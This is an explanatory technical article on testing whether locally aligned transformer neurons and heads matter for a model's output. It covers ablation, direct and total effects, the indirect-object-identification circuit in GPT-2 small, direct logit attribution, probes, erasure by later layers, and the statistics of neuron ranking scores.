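# Ablation and suppression as tests of whether locally aligned transformer components are needed for the final output

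## How components contribute to a transformer's output, and what ablation changes

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have many such parts. Even GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 144 attention heads and tens of thousands of neurons, so researchers look for scores that take little compute and tell them where to start. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed such a score for neurons. A neuron scores well if its output consistently points in the same direction as the combined output of its layer across many inputs from one domain, such as Python programming.

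A high local alignment score can't show on its own that the model's answer depends on a neuron, because the score covers only the neuron's own layer and many more layers may follow. The usual test is ablation, which means disabling the neuron, running the model again, and checking whether the answer changes. What this test measures depends on how the neuron's output reaches the answer.

### The residual stream

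A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Each token position has its own vector, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

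Each layer reads the residual stream through a linear projection, performs a computation, and adds the result back to the stream. A component's write is the vector it adds on a given input. The stream does no processing itself, and layers pass information to later layers only through it. A write stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading in information and writing out its negative.

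Layers come in two kinds, which alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head moves information between token positions. At a given position the head assigns a weight to every position up to that point, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the mixture to the stream. The heads in a layer act independently, so the layer's output is simply the sum of theirs. The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Neuron $j$ has an activation $a_j$, a single number that depends on the input, and a fixed vector of output weights $\mathbf{w}_j$. Its write is the product of the two, and the layer's whole update is the sum

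$$\Delta \mathbf{r} = \sum_j a_j \mathbf{w}_j .$$

A component can be an attention head or an MLP neuron. It can also be something finer, such as one output channel of an attention layer (which *RACE* scores alongside the MLP neurons) or a feature that a separate model has learned to pick out of the activations. Because the contributions of these components are added together, researchers can remove one and leave the rest of the sum in place.

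### From writes to logits

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream by dividing it by a factor $\sigma$ that grows with the stream's overall size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Because the final stream is a sum of writes, the logits are nearly a sum too. Leaving out constants, the logit of token $t$ is

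$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_c \mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}_c ,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_c$ is the write of component $c$ at the final position and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the direction that the unembedding assigns to token $t$. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out the condition attached to this. The logits are linear in the writes only so long as $\sigma$ stays at the value it had in the original run. In reality $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, so removing one component slightly rescales the contribution of all the others.

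A single logit is hard to interpret because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen incorrect one. The subtraction cancels any such constant and gives the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so a difference of zero means the two tokens are equally likely. However, the measure ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so it can be large and positive even when a third token has most of the probability.

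### Ablation and the routes by which it acts

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that does not carry its normal information about the input, such as zero, an average, or the component's activation on some other text. Suppression is a form of ablation in which the experimenter sets selected activations to zero or scales them down while the model runs. Wang, Liu and colleagues test their high-scoring neurons by zeroing the activations during inference, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and measuring benchmark accuracy before and after.

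For a single MLP neuron the intervention itself is tiny. The layer's update changes from $\Delta \mathbf{r}$ to $\Delta \mathbf{r} - a_j \mathbf{w}_j$, and that is all the experimenter does. But every later layer now reads a different stream and may compute something different from it. Take the smallest case, in which component A feeds a later component B and both feed the output:

- A → output
- A → B → output

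Suppose A's write adds 2 to the logit difference, and B, responding to A, adds another 1 but would add nothing without A. If A is ablated and the model recomputes everything downstream, the logit difference falls by 3, which is the total effect. The direct effect is the fall of 2 that results from ablating A while holding B at its value from the intact run. The indirect effect is the fall of 1 that results from leaving A intact and setting B to the value it would take with A ablated. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total as long as $\sigma$ is constant. McGrath and colleagues give formal definitions of all three, borrowed from causal inference, and note that an ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

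If B responds to A by subtracting 1.5 instead of adding 1, A's direct effect stays the same, but ablating A also removes B's subtraction, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5. If instead A's write has no component along the answer's direction, and B adds 3 whenever A is active and nothing otherwise, A's direct effect is zero but its total effect is as large as in the first example. Ranking these cases by A's write alone would therefore put A's total effects in the wrong order.

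A big practical advantage of the direct effect is that it needs no ablation. McGrath and colleagues show that multiplying a layer's write by the unembedding, with $\sigma$ fixed, gives the size of the direct effect of setting that write to zero. A component can boost the correct next token itself, or it can produce an intermediate result for later components to use. The direct effect captures only the boost, whereas ablation captures both (Rushing and Nanda, 2024, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*).

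The model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the last token, and only attention heads carry information between positions. A component that writes at an earlier position therefore has no direct effect on that prediction, but it can have a large indirect effect through later attention heads.

### The running example: indirect object identification

The most thoroughly studied example of these distinctions comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which investigates how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the natural wrong answer is "John", the subject. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

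The researchers built their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the indirect object's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the subject's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 on a single sentence makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

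| Class | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
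| Name-mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and write it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the name movers' job if those are disabled |

In the small diagram, the name movers correspond to B and an S-inhibition head to A. The S-inhibition head contributes mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so its effect on the answer is largely indirect. The duplicate-token heads come earlier still and write at the second "John" rather than the last token, so they have no direct effect on the prediction.

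The definition of a direct effect varies between papers. To find the heads that affect the output directly, Wang, Variengien and colleagues used path patching, a method they developed that changes what one head sends along chosen routes while holding the other heads at their original values. They let the MLP layers recompute, so they count a head's influence on the output through an MLP as direct. McGrath and colleagues use a stricter definition that holds everything else fixed, which makes the same influence indirect.

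*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still uses this example, treating the three name movers and eight backups as the correct answers when testing a new method for finding backup components.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if supplying its normal activity makes the behaviour appear, for instance when an experimenter copies that activity into a run on a garbled prompt where the model would otherwise fail. Neither property implies the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues describe an imaginary model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. Each circuit is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other still works without it. If the model needed both circuits, each would be necessary but not sufficient. The backup heads suggest that the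 real model is at least partly redundant on IOI.

Both properties also hold only under stated conditions, which include the inputs, the replacement value, and the measure of the output.

The intact model's logit difference depends on the prompts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues added a sentence in which "Mary" occurs a second time ("Mary had a good day"), so that repetition no longer singles out "John". The intact model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model now preferred the subject about 23% of the time. A head that is necessary on the original templates may not be necessary on these. Gong and colleagues start from an intact logit difference of 2.57 for the same model on nominally the same task, presumably because their prompts differ in smaller ways.

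The value that replaces a component's output determines which information the ablation removes. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues disabled a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the information the model needs for the task. Using that average could therefore make a head look dispensable even if it looked indispensable with the one they chose.

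The measured effect of an ablation can also depend heavily on the output measure. In the original experiments, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports the model's accuracy on IOI as 79.7%, which may reflect a stricter scoring rule, different prompts, or both. An ablation that halved the probability of "Mary" would count as a serious failure if measured by probability, but could leave the ranking of the two names unchanged.

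### Aligned, needed, or needed for this behaviour

We can now split the question about the neuron into three. Is the component aligned, meaning that what it writes points along some chosen direction? Does the model need it to produce the answer? And does the model need it for this behaviour in particular, or for nearly everything it does?

The name mover heads are aligned with the answer. The more strongly one of them attends to a name, the further its write points in that name's output direction, with a correlation above 0.81. *RACE* uses a different direction, comparing a neuron with its own layer's update, so a claim of alignment must include the direction it refers to. It is less clear whether the model needs the name movers, because eight other heads can take over their function.

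Another reason to doubt that the name mover heads are specific to IOI is that they copy names reliably. Wang, Variengien and colleagues computed what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads that copy names this reliably are probably useful in many sentences without an indirect object, so disabling them could also harm the model's performance outside the task.

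Wang, Liu and colleagues select neurons by their alignment scores and test their effect on behaviour separately. They suppress the selected neurons and measure accuracy on the target domain and on unrelated benchmarks. Suppressing a neuron that the model needs for ordinary English would make the model fail a coding test, but also most other tests, which is why they include the unrelated benchmarks. They can also exclude any neuron that scores highly on general text before suppressing the rest.

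## What local alignment measures

To score a component for local alignment, a researcher chooses a direction and measures how far the component's write extends along it. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the write and $\mathbf{d}$ the direction, the score is the dot product $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{d}$. Nothing in the model changes, so an ordinary run supplies everything needed to score every component. The main choice is the direction, and three are common:

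- the update that the component's own layer makes on that input
- the direction that the unembedding assigns to an output token, which gives direct logit attribution
- the weight vector of a probe, meaning a small classifier that someone has trained to detect a property such as toxicity from the model's activations

### The layer's own update

Wang, Liu and colleagues take their direction from the layer's update, $\Delta\mathbf{r} = \sum_j \mathbf{v}_j$, where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the write of neuron $j$. Dividing the update by its length gives a unit vector $\mathbf{d}$, and the score is

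$$e_j = \mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{d} = \frac{\Delta\mathbf{r}}{\lVert \Delta\mathbf{r} \rVert} .$$

The same formula applies to the output channels of an attention layer, since each channel also writes a number times a fixed vector. A positive score means the neuron's write points partly along the update, and a negative score means it points partly against it. A neuron can be very active and still score near zero if its write is nearly perpendicular to the update.

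The scores in a layer add up to the length of the update, because

$$\sum_j e_j = \Big(\sum_j \mathbf{v}_j\Big) \cdot \mathbf{d} = \Delta\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{d} = \lVert \Delta\mathbf{r} \rVert .$$

Each score $e_j$ is therefore a neuron's share of the update's length, and some shares are negative. Each neuron's write also has a part $\mathbf{q}_j$ at right angles to the update, so $\mathbf{v}_j = e_j\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{q}_j$. Summing over neurons gives $\Delta\mathbf{r} = \lVert\Delta\mathbf{r}\rVert\,\mathbf{d} + \sum_j \mathbf{q}_j$. The first term on the right already equals $\Delta\mathbf{r}$, so the $\mathbf{q}_j$ sum to zero.

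The score is also a rate of change. Multiply neuron $j$'s write by a factor $\alpha$ and leave the other neurons alone. The squared length of the update becomes

$$\lVert\Delta\mathbf{r}\rVert^2 + 2(\alpha-1)\,\Delta\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j + (\alpha-1)^2\lVert\mathbf{v}_j\rVert^2 .$$

Differentiating the length itself at $\alpha = 1$ gives $\Delta\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j / \lVert\Delta\mathbf{r}\rVert$, which is $e_j$ again.

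For example, a layer of three neurons might write (3, 0), (1.5, 2) and (−0.5, −2) to a two-dimensional stream. These writes sum to (4, 0), so $\mathbf{d}$ is (1, 0) and the scores are 3, 1.5 and −0.5. The scores add up to 4, the length of the update. The parts of the writes at right angles to $\mathbf{d}$ are 0, 2 and −2, which cancel.

Scaling the second neuron up by 10% turns the update into (4.15, 0.2). Its length rises by about 0.155, close to the 0.15 that the score predicted. Removing the neuron is a much larger change. It leaves (2.5, −2), so the length falls by only 0.8 instead of the predicted 1.5, and the update rotates by about 39 degrees because neuron 2 no longer cancels the sideways write of neuron 3. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model that Wang, Liu and colleagues study, has 9,728 neurons in each MLP layer, so removing one will usually be a small change. But their suppression experiments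 often remove 1% of a layer at once, and the rate of change may then be a poor guide even to what happens inside the layer.

The identities also mean that neurons can get positive scores without any coordination. The scores sum to a length, so their average is always positive. Each neuron's write is also part of the update it is compared with, so every active neuron would get a positive score even if all the neurons wrote at right angles to one another. Showing that a neuron is unusually well aligned therefore requires comparing its score with the score expected by chance.

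### An output token's direction

Direct logit attribution uses the direction $\mathbf{u}_t$ of an output token $t$ instead. A component's score is its own term in the sum that makes up the token's logit,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}_c ,$$

with $\sigma$ kept at its value from the original run. To score a logit difference, use the correct token's direction minus the incorrect one's. The result is in logits, so it looks like a statement about the answer, whereas a share of a layer's update plainly isn't one.

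An attention head's write is a sum over the positions it reads from, so its contribution to a logit can be split by source position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to compare how much two parts of a prompt add to the next token's logit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses a similar split to find heads that retrieve an answer whose wording differs from the passage it comes from. In its example, two heads both read the words "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki". One gives the words an attention weight of 0.30 but scores about zero because it writes at right angles to "Yuki". The other gives them a weight of only 0.08 but scores 1.3 because it writes towards "Yuki", so ranking the heads by attention would reverse their order. The full score adds up a head's contributions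 from the relevant passage, subtracts a length-adjusted total for the rest of the text, and averages the result over the tokens of correct answers.

One of the two shortcuts in direct logit attribution is to hold the normalisation factor $\sigma$ fixed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error. For every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. Direct logit attribution's error was 49% of the average size of this true direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). When they fine-tuned a version of the model with a constant in place of the varying factor, the error fell to zero, as expected from the algebra. The 49% error applies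 to single logits and may not carry over to logit differences, but it is large enough to make small gaps between heads in a ranking unreliable.

The other shortcut is to skip every layer after the component. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) points out that this assumes a direction written to the stream stays there until the end. Recomputing $\sigma$ does not remove this assumption.

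### The weight vector of a probe

A probe lets researchers score components against a concept that no single token captures. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to distinguish toxic from non-toxic comments using the final layer's residual stream, averaged over token positions. It correctly classified more than 91% of held-out comments in each of four models. They scored each neuron by projecting what it adds to the residual stream onto the probe's unit-length weight vector. They did this before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and took the difference as the neuron's contribution to making the model less toxic.

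A probe's accuracy shows that its direction carries information about toxicity, but not that the model uses that direction. Yang and colleagues tested for this by subtracting a multiple of the probe vector from the final layer's stream as the model generated text. Toxicity scores fell in all four models, for example from 0.545 to 0.310 in GPT-2 Medium, so the direction affects the output.

The neurons most aligned with the probe mattered much less. The researchers picked the 256 neurons whose output weights had the highest cosine similarity to the probe and set their activations to their post-DPO averages. This reproduced 23.9% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Cosine similarity ignores how active a neuron is, so ranking neurons by what they actually write to the residual stream might have done better.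 The experiment also tests only how much these neurons contribute to DPO's effect, not whether the original model needs them to produce toxic text.

The three-neuron layer shows how much local alignment depends on the direction used to measure it. Suppose the answer token's direction is (0, 1), a probe's weight vector is (0.6, 0.8), and $\sigma$ is 1.

| Neuron | Write | Score along the layer's update | Score along the token's direction | Score along the probe |
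|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (1.5, 2) | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −2) | −0.5 | −2 | −1.9 |
| Whole layer | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |

Neuron 1 accounts for three quarters of the update's length but contributes nothing towards the token. Neuron 2 ranks first on the other two measures. The layer as a whole makes no direct contribution towards the token, even though two of its neurons make large, opposite contributions.

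### From single positions to a ranking

A neuron's score at one position is weak evidence of its usual role, so Wang, Liu and colleagues collect scores at many positions. On coding and maths benchmarks, they score every neuron at every token the model generates, excluding the prompt. On ordinary text, they score every position as the model reads the passage in a single pass. With Qwen3-4B, the 378 Python problems of the MBPP+ benchmark yield 98,560 positions, and the 500 problems of MATH-500 yield 705,426.

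They model a neuron's scores as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. A weak prior centred on zero, combined with the data, gives an estimate $\mu_j$ of the mean and an uncertainty $\sigma_{\mu,j}$ about it. The neuron's final score is the lower end of a one-sided 95% credible interval,

$$\mu_j - t\,\sigma_{\mu,j} ,$$

where $t$ is the 95th percentile of the relevant Student's t distribution. If the bound is negative, the neuron gets zero. With $n$ positions, a sample mean $\bar{e}_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$, the bound is close to $\bar{e}_j - 1.645\,s_j/\sqrt{n}$ once $n$ is large.

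The bound is meant to favour neurons that are steadily aligned over neurons that fire strongly on a few inputs. But it penalises uncertainty about the mean, which shrinks as data accumulates even if the scores stay erratic. At 98,560 positions, the deduction is about half a percent of one standard deviation. For example, a steady neuron might score exactly 1 everywhere, while a bursty one scores 10 at 11% of positions and 0 at the other 89%, for a mean of 1.1. The steady neuron has the higher bound with 100 positions, at about 0.96 to 0.58, but the bursty one has the higher bound with 98,560, at 1.08 to 1.00.

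On the full dataset, the bound should rank most neurons almost exactly as the plain mean would. The two rankings still lead to different accuracies after suppression, presumably because some neurons' scores vary greatly around their means.

"Consistent" also has an unusual meaning here, because the score measures only a neuron's consistency with its layer. The layer's update changes direction from one position to the next, and a neuron's activation can change sign. A neuron that writes (2, 0) where the update points right and (−2, 0) where it points left scores 2 both times, though it has pushed the stream in opposite directions.

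Scoring a neuron on more data gives a more precise estimate of its average share of its layer's update, but this still isn't evidence about the output, because it doesn't show whether any later layer uses what the neuron writes. Even with only ten problems in the scoring set, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that 81.75% of neurons had a credible bound above zero, and 62.24% still did at 99.9% confidence. The model can't depend specially on four fifths of its neurons for writing Python, so researchers have to select neurons by rank, and the credible bound adds little to the ranking at this sample size.

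### How many observations there really are

The formula for the bound treats the 98,560 positions as independent, but they aren't. They come from 378 problems, an average of about 261 per problem. Positions in the same answer share a task, variable names and much of their preceding text, and the model generates each token from the ones before it.

Statisticians have a name for counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units: pseudoreplication, a term that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from Hurlbert. The usual correction is the design effect. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets it out, if each cluster has $m$ members on average and the correlation within a cluster is $\rho$, then

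$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho ,$$

and dividing the number of observations by this gives the effective sample size. For MBPP+, $m$ is about 261, so even a weak correlation has a big effect.

| Correlation within a problem | Design effect | Effective sample size | Factor by which the interval is too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 27,400 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 3,650 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 131 | 750 | 11 |

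The right row depends on the neuron. One that responds to a particular kind of problem, such as sorting, will have a high correlation within problems, whereas one that responds to closing brackets may have almost none. For comparison, *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, measured a correlation of 0.171 among responses to the same prompt. This reduced the effective sample size from 8,830 responses to 1,716, so the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. Correcting for this did not change the direction of any main effect.

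Correlation could change the ranking of neurons as well as the width of the intervals. If the bursty neuron's scores had a correlation of 0.5 within problems, its bound would fall from 1.08 to about 0.91, and the steady neuron would rank above it. A simple remedy is to average each neuron's scores within a problem and then compute the bound from the 378 averages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise computes most of its statistics within each prompt's cluster before comparing clusters.

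Taking one token per problem would also avoid the clustering, but it changes what the score measures. When Wang, Liu and colleagues used only the first generated token, suppressing the neurons they found harmed coding performance far less. They suspect they had too few observations. Another explanation is that the first token of an answer often has little to do with code.

They also have some evidence that the ranking is fairly stable, which is more relevant here than the interval because it comes from varying the number of problems. They ranked neurons on subsets of MBPP+ and used the Jaccard index to compare the top 1% in each layer with the top 1% from all 378 problems. The index is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

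| Problems | MLP neurons | Attention channels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. Each subset is part of the full set it is compared with, so the overlap would approach 1 as the subset grew, however noisy the scores were. Comparing two disjoint halves of the benchmark would be fairer. Even so, an overlap of 0.82 from about a quarter of the problems suggests that the top of the ranking isn't just noise from a few programs.

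### Why score against the layer instead of the answer

Wang, Liu and colleagues gave several reasons not to score every neuron against the answer token, although doing so seems more natural if the answer is what matters.

Early layers do work that the output vocabulary can't express. A neuron may help to parse a sentence or mark a repeated word long before the model has computed an answer, and what it writes to the residual stream may have no component along the answer's direction. This often makes methods that read intermediate layers through the unembedding unreliable. Researchers built the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, to improve on them. A local score at least registers such a neuron. The duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit are a clear example of the problem, since direct logit attribution at the last token assigns them no credit.

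Erasure is also a good reason not to read direct logit attribution as an effect on the answer. Later layers can remove a direction that an earlier component wrote, so a projection onto the answer may count something that never reaches the final output. But this doesn't favour the local score, because a neuron whose output is later erased also keeps its full local score.

The third reason is depth bias. Late layers work in directions closer to the output vocabulary, so a score based on the answer may rank late components highest even if the model also needs some earlier ones. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with the toxicity probe, which they trained on the last layer. The changes they measured along it grew with depth and were negligible in roughly the first ten layers. In reward models, which score responses by projecting onto a trained weight vector, *reward-lens* (2026) found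 that the late MLP layers with the largest projections had almost no effect when patched.

However, a concentration of high scores in late layers isn't always an artefact. Gema and colleagues saw one in several models and suspected that their projection method caused it, because the method skips the later layers. In Gemma-3-27B, the pattern remained after they corrected the projections with a tuned lens. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they ranked heads by activation patching instead, and the top ten were again mostly in the upper layers. But the two methods agreed on only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The projection seems to have identified the right region of the network, but not reliably the heads that matter most within it.

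Wang, Liu and colleagues report that their local scores also rise with depth, on both code and maths. The first identity may explain this. The average score in a layer is the length of the layer's update divided by its number of neurons, so layers that make longer updates have higher average scores. To correct for this, they rank neurons within each layer and take the same number from every layer. The same correction could be applied to direct logit attribution, so the best remaining reason for choosing the local direction is the work of early layers.

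Because of that choice, the score contains no information about what happens after the layer. Suppose that the next layer reads only the second coordinate of the stream, and that no other layer uses the first. In the intact model, the three neurons' contributions to the second coordinate sum to zero. Removing neuron 1, which has the highest local score, changes nothing that the model uses, while removing neuron 3, which has the lowest, changes the sum from 0 to 2. Wang, Liu and colleagues write that final behavioral relevance "is then tested separately through targeted suppression and reference-set filtering."

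## Why alignment does not establish an effect on the output

When a component scores highly for local alignment, it is tempting to conclude that the model's answer depends on it. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The component writes along a direction $\mathbf{d}$.
2. The write survives the later layers, or at least lasts until something reads it.
3. The output uses what lies along $\mathbf{d}$, either directly or through a later component.
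4. If the component were missing, nothing else would supply the same thing.

Alignment is evidence only for the first, because the other three are about the rest of the network.

In the three-neuron layer, neuron 1 writes (3, 0) of the total (4, 0), yet removing it changes nothing if the next layer reads only the second coordinate. With other later layers, the same neuron can matter a great deal, or fail to matter for quite different reasons:

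| What follows the layer | Output with neuron 1 | Output without neuron 1 | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output reads the first coordinate | 4 | 1 | All four premises hold |
| A later component cancels the first coordinate before the output reads it | 0 | 0 | The write does not survive |
| The output reads the second coordinate | 0 | 0 | Nothing uses the direction |
| A later component tops the first coordinate up to 4 | 4 | 4 | Something else supplies it |

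Neuron 1's local score is 3 in every row. The backup heads in the IOI circuit resemble the last row. Researchers have also found real cases of cancelled writes and unused directions.

### Writes that later layers erase

Janiak and colleagues found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer that Neel Nanda trained on web text and Python code. To follow a write through the network, they used the projection ratio

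$$\text{PR}(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2} ,$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the write and $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the stream still contains the whole write, and a ratio of 0 means that nothing remains along its direction.

They computed this for every head and MLP layer on 300 samples of the model's training text. The most striking result was for head 0.2, whose ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote to the stream and stayed there until the end of layer 1. The ratio fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2 ran. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they removed about 91% of its output in the median case.

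This could have been a coincidence, since the six heads might write in that direction regardless of head 0.2's output. To check, the researchers subtracted that output from the stream that the six heads use to compute their values (the content an attention head moves) and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91, so the six heads cancel head 0.2's write because they read it.

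Direct logit attribution is misleading for these heads. At each position in 30 samples, Janiak and colleagues took the model's two most likely next tokens and calculated how much head 0.2 appeared to favour one over the other. They did the same for the part of the six layer 2 heads' output that came from reading head 0.2. The two sets of values had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the six heads cancelled about 61% of what head 0.2 appeared to add. A researcher who looked at head 0.2 alone would credit it with promoting a token, and might then conclude that the layer 2 heads suppress that token, although much of this is the layer 2 heads removing what head 0.2 wrote.

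Janiak and colleagues also wrote prompts to make the problem obvious. The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and under direct logit attribution, head 0.2 appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head unrelated text instead, its apparent contribution stayed the same across 300 replacements, while those of the other heads with the largest apparent contributions changed a lot. Head 0.2 therefore writes much the same thing along this direction whatever the text, so this output can't be how the model identifies "bottom" as the word that fits the sentence. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant contribution like this can cancel out.

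None of this shows that head 0.2 is unnecessary in GELU-4L. The head's output stays intact throughout layer 1, so other components can use it before layer 2 removes it. The researchers include this use in their definition of erasure. They did not measure how the model's predictions change when the head is absent. Erasure undermines the claim that the head contributes directly to the logits, but the head could still have a large indirect effect. The evidence also comes from a single head in a very small model.

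### Directions that the model does not use

A component's write can survive to the end of the network without affecting the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made an early version of this argument about probes in *Amnesic Probing*. They asked whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses the grammatical information that probes can find in it.

In "Amnesic Probing," Elazar et al. (2021) first trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors that feed BERT's word predictions. They then projected out the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with about 94% of the time before any removal.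 As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy from guessing the most common label | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removal | BERT's accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
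| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The phrase-boundary results matter most here, because a probe can find the boundaries fairly reliably, yet BERT predicts words slightly better when that information is removed. Removing part-of-speech information, however, does far more harm than removing random directions. Removing dependency information also makes BERT's predictions much worse, but this is weak evidence that BERT uses it, because the removal takes out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing any 738 would ruin most predictions.

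Elazar and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.085 between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to the model. This correlation is based on just six properties, so the true relationship could be almost anything, and their result on phrase boundaries is much better evidence for their argument.

The conclusion depends on the task. The table comes from runs where the word BERT had to predict was visible in its input. With the word hidden, as it usually is in training, removing the starts of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing the ends lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal lowered it to 57.5% and 57.3%. BERT may therefore make a little use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden. The researchers also suggest that earlier layers may already have used them.

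Even if a model uses a direction, the components best aligned with it may not be the ones that matter for its output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to each. The probe is a direction in the layer 20 residual stream that separates true statements from false ones. Given one of each, it ranks the true one higher about 98% of the time.

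Their components were the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates the stream as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by an activation. This one has 16,384 features, only some of which are active on a given input. The researchers ranked the features in two ways. One used the dot product of a feature's direction with the probe's weight vector, regardless of how active the feature was. The other used the gradient, which is how fast the model's logit difference between "True" and "False" changes with the feature's activation.

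The rankings had little in common. They shared only 12 of their top 100 features, although that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. The rank correlation across features was 0.10.

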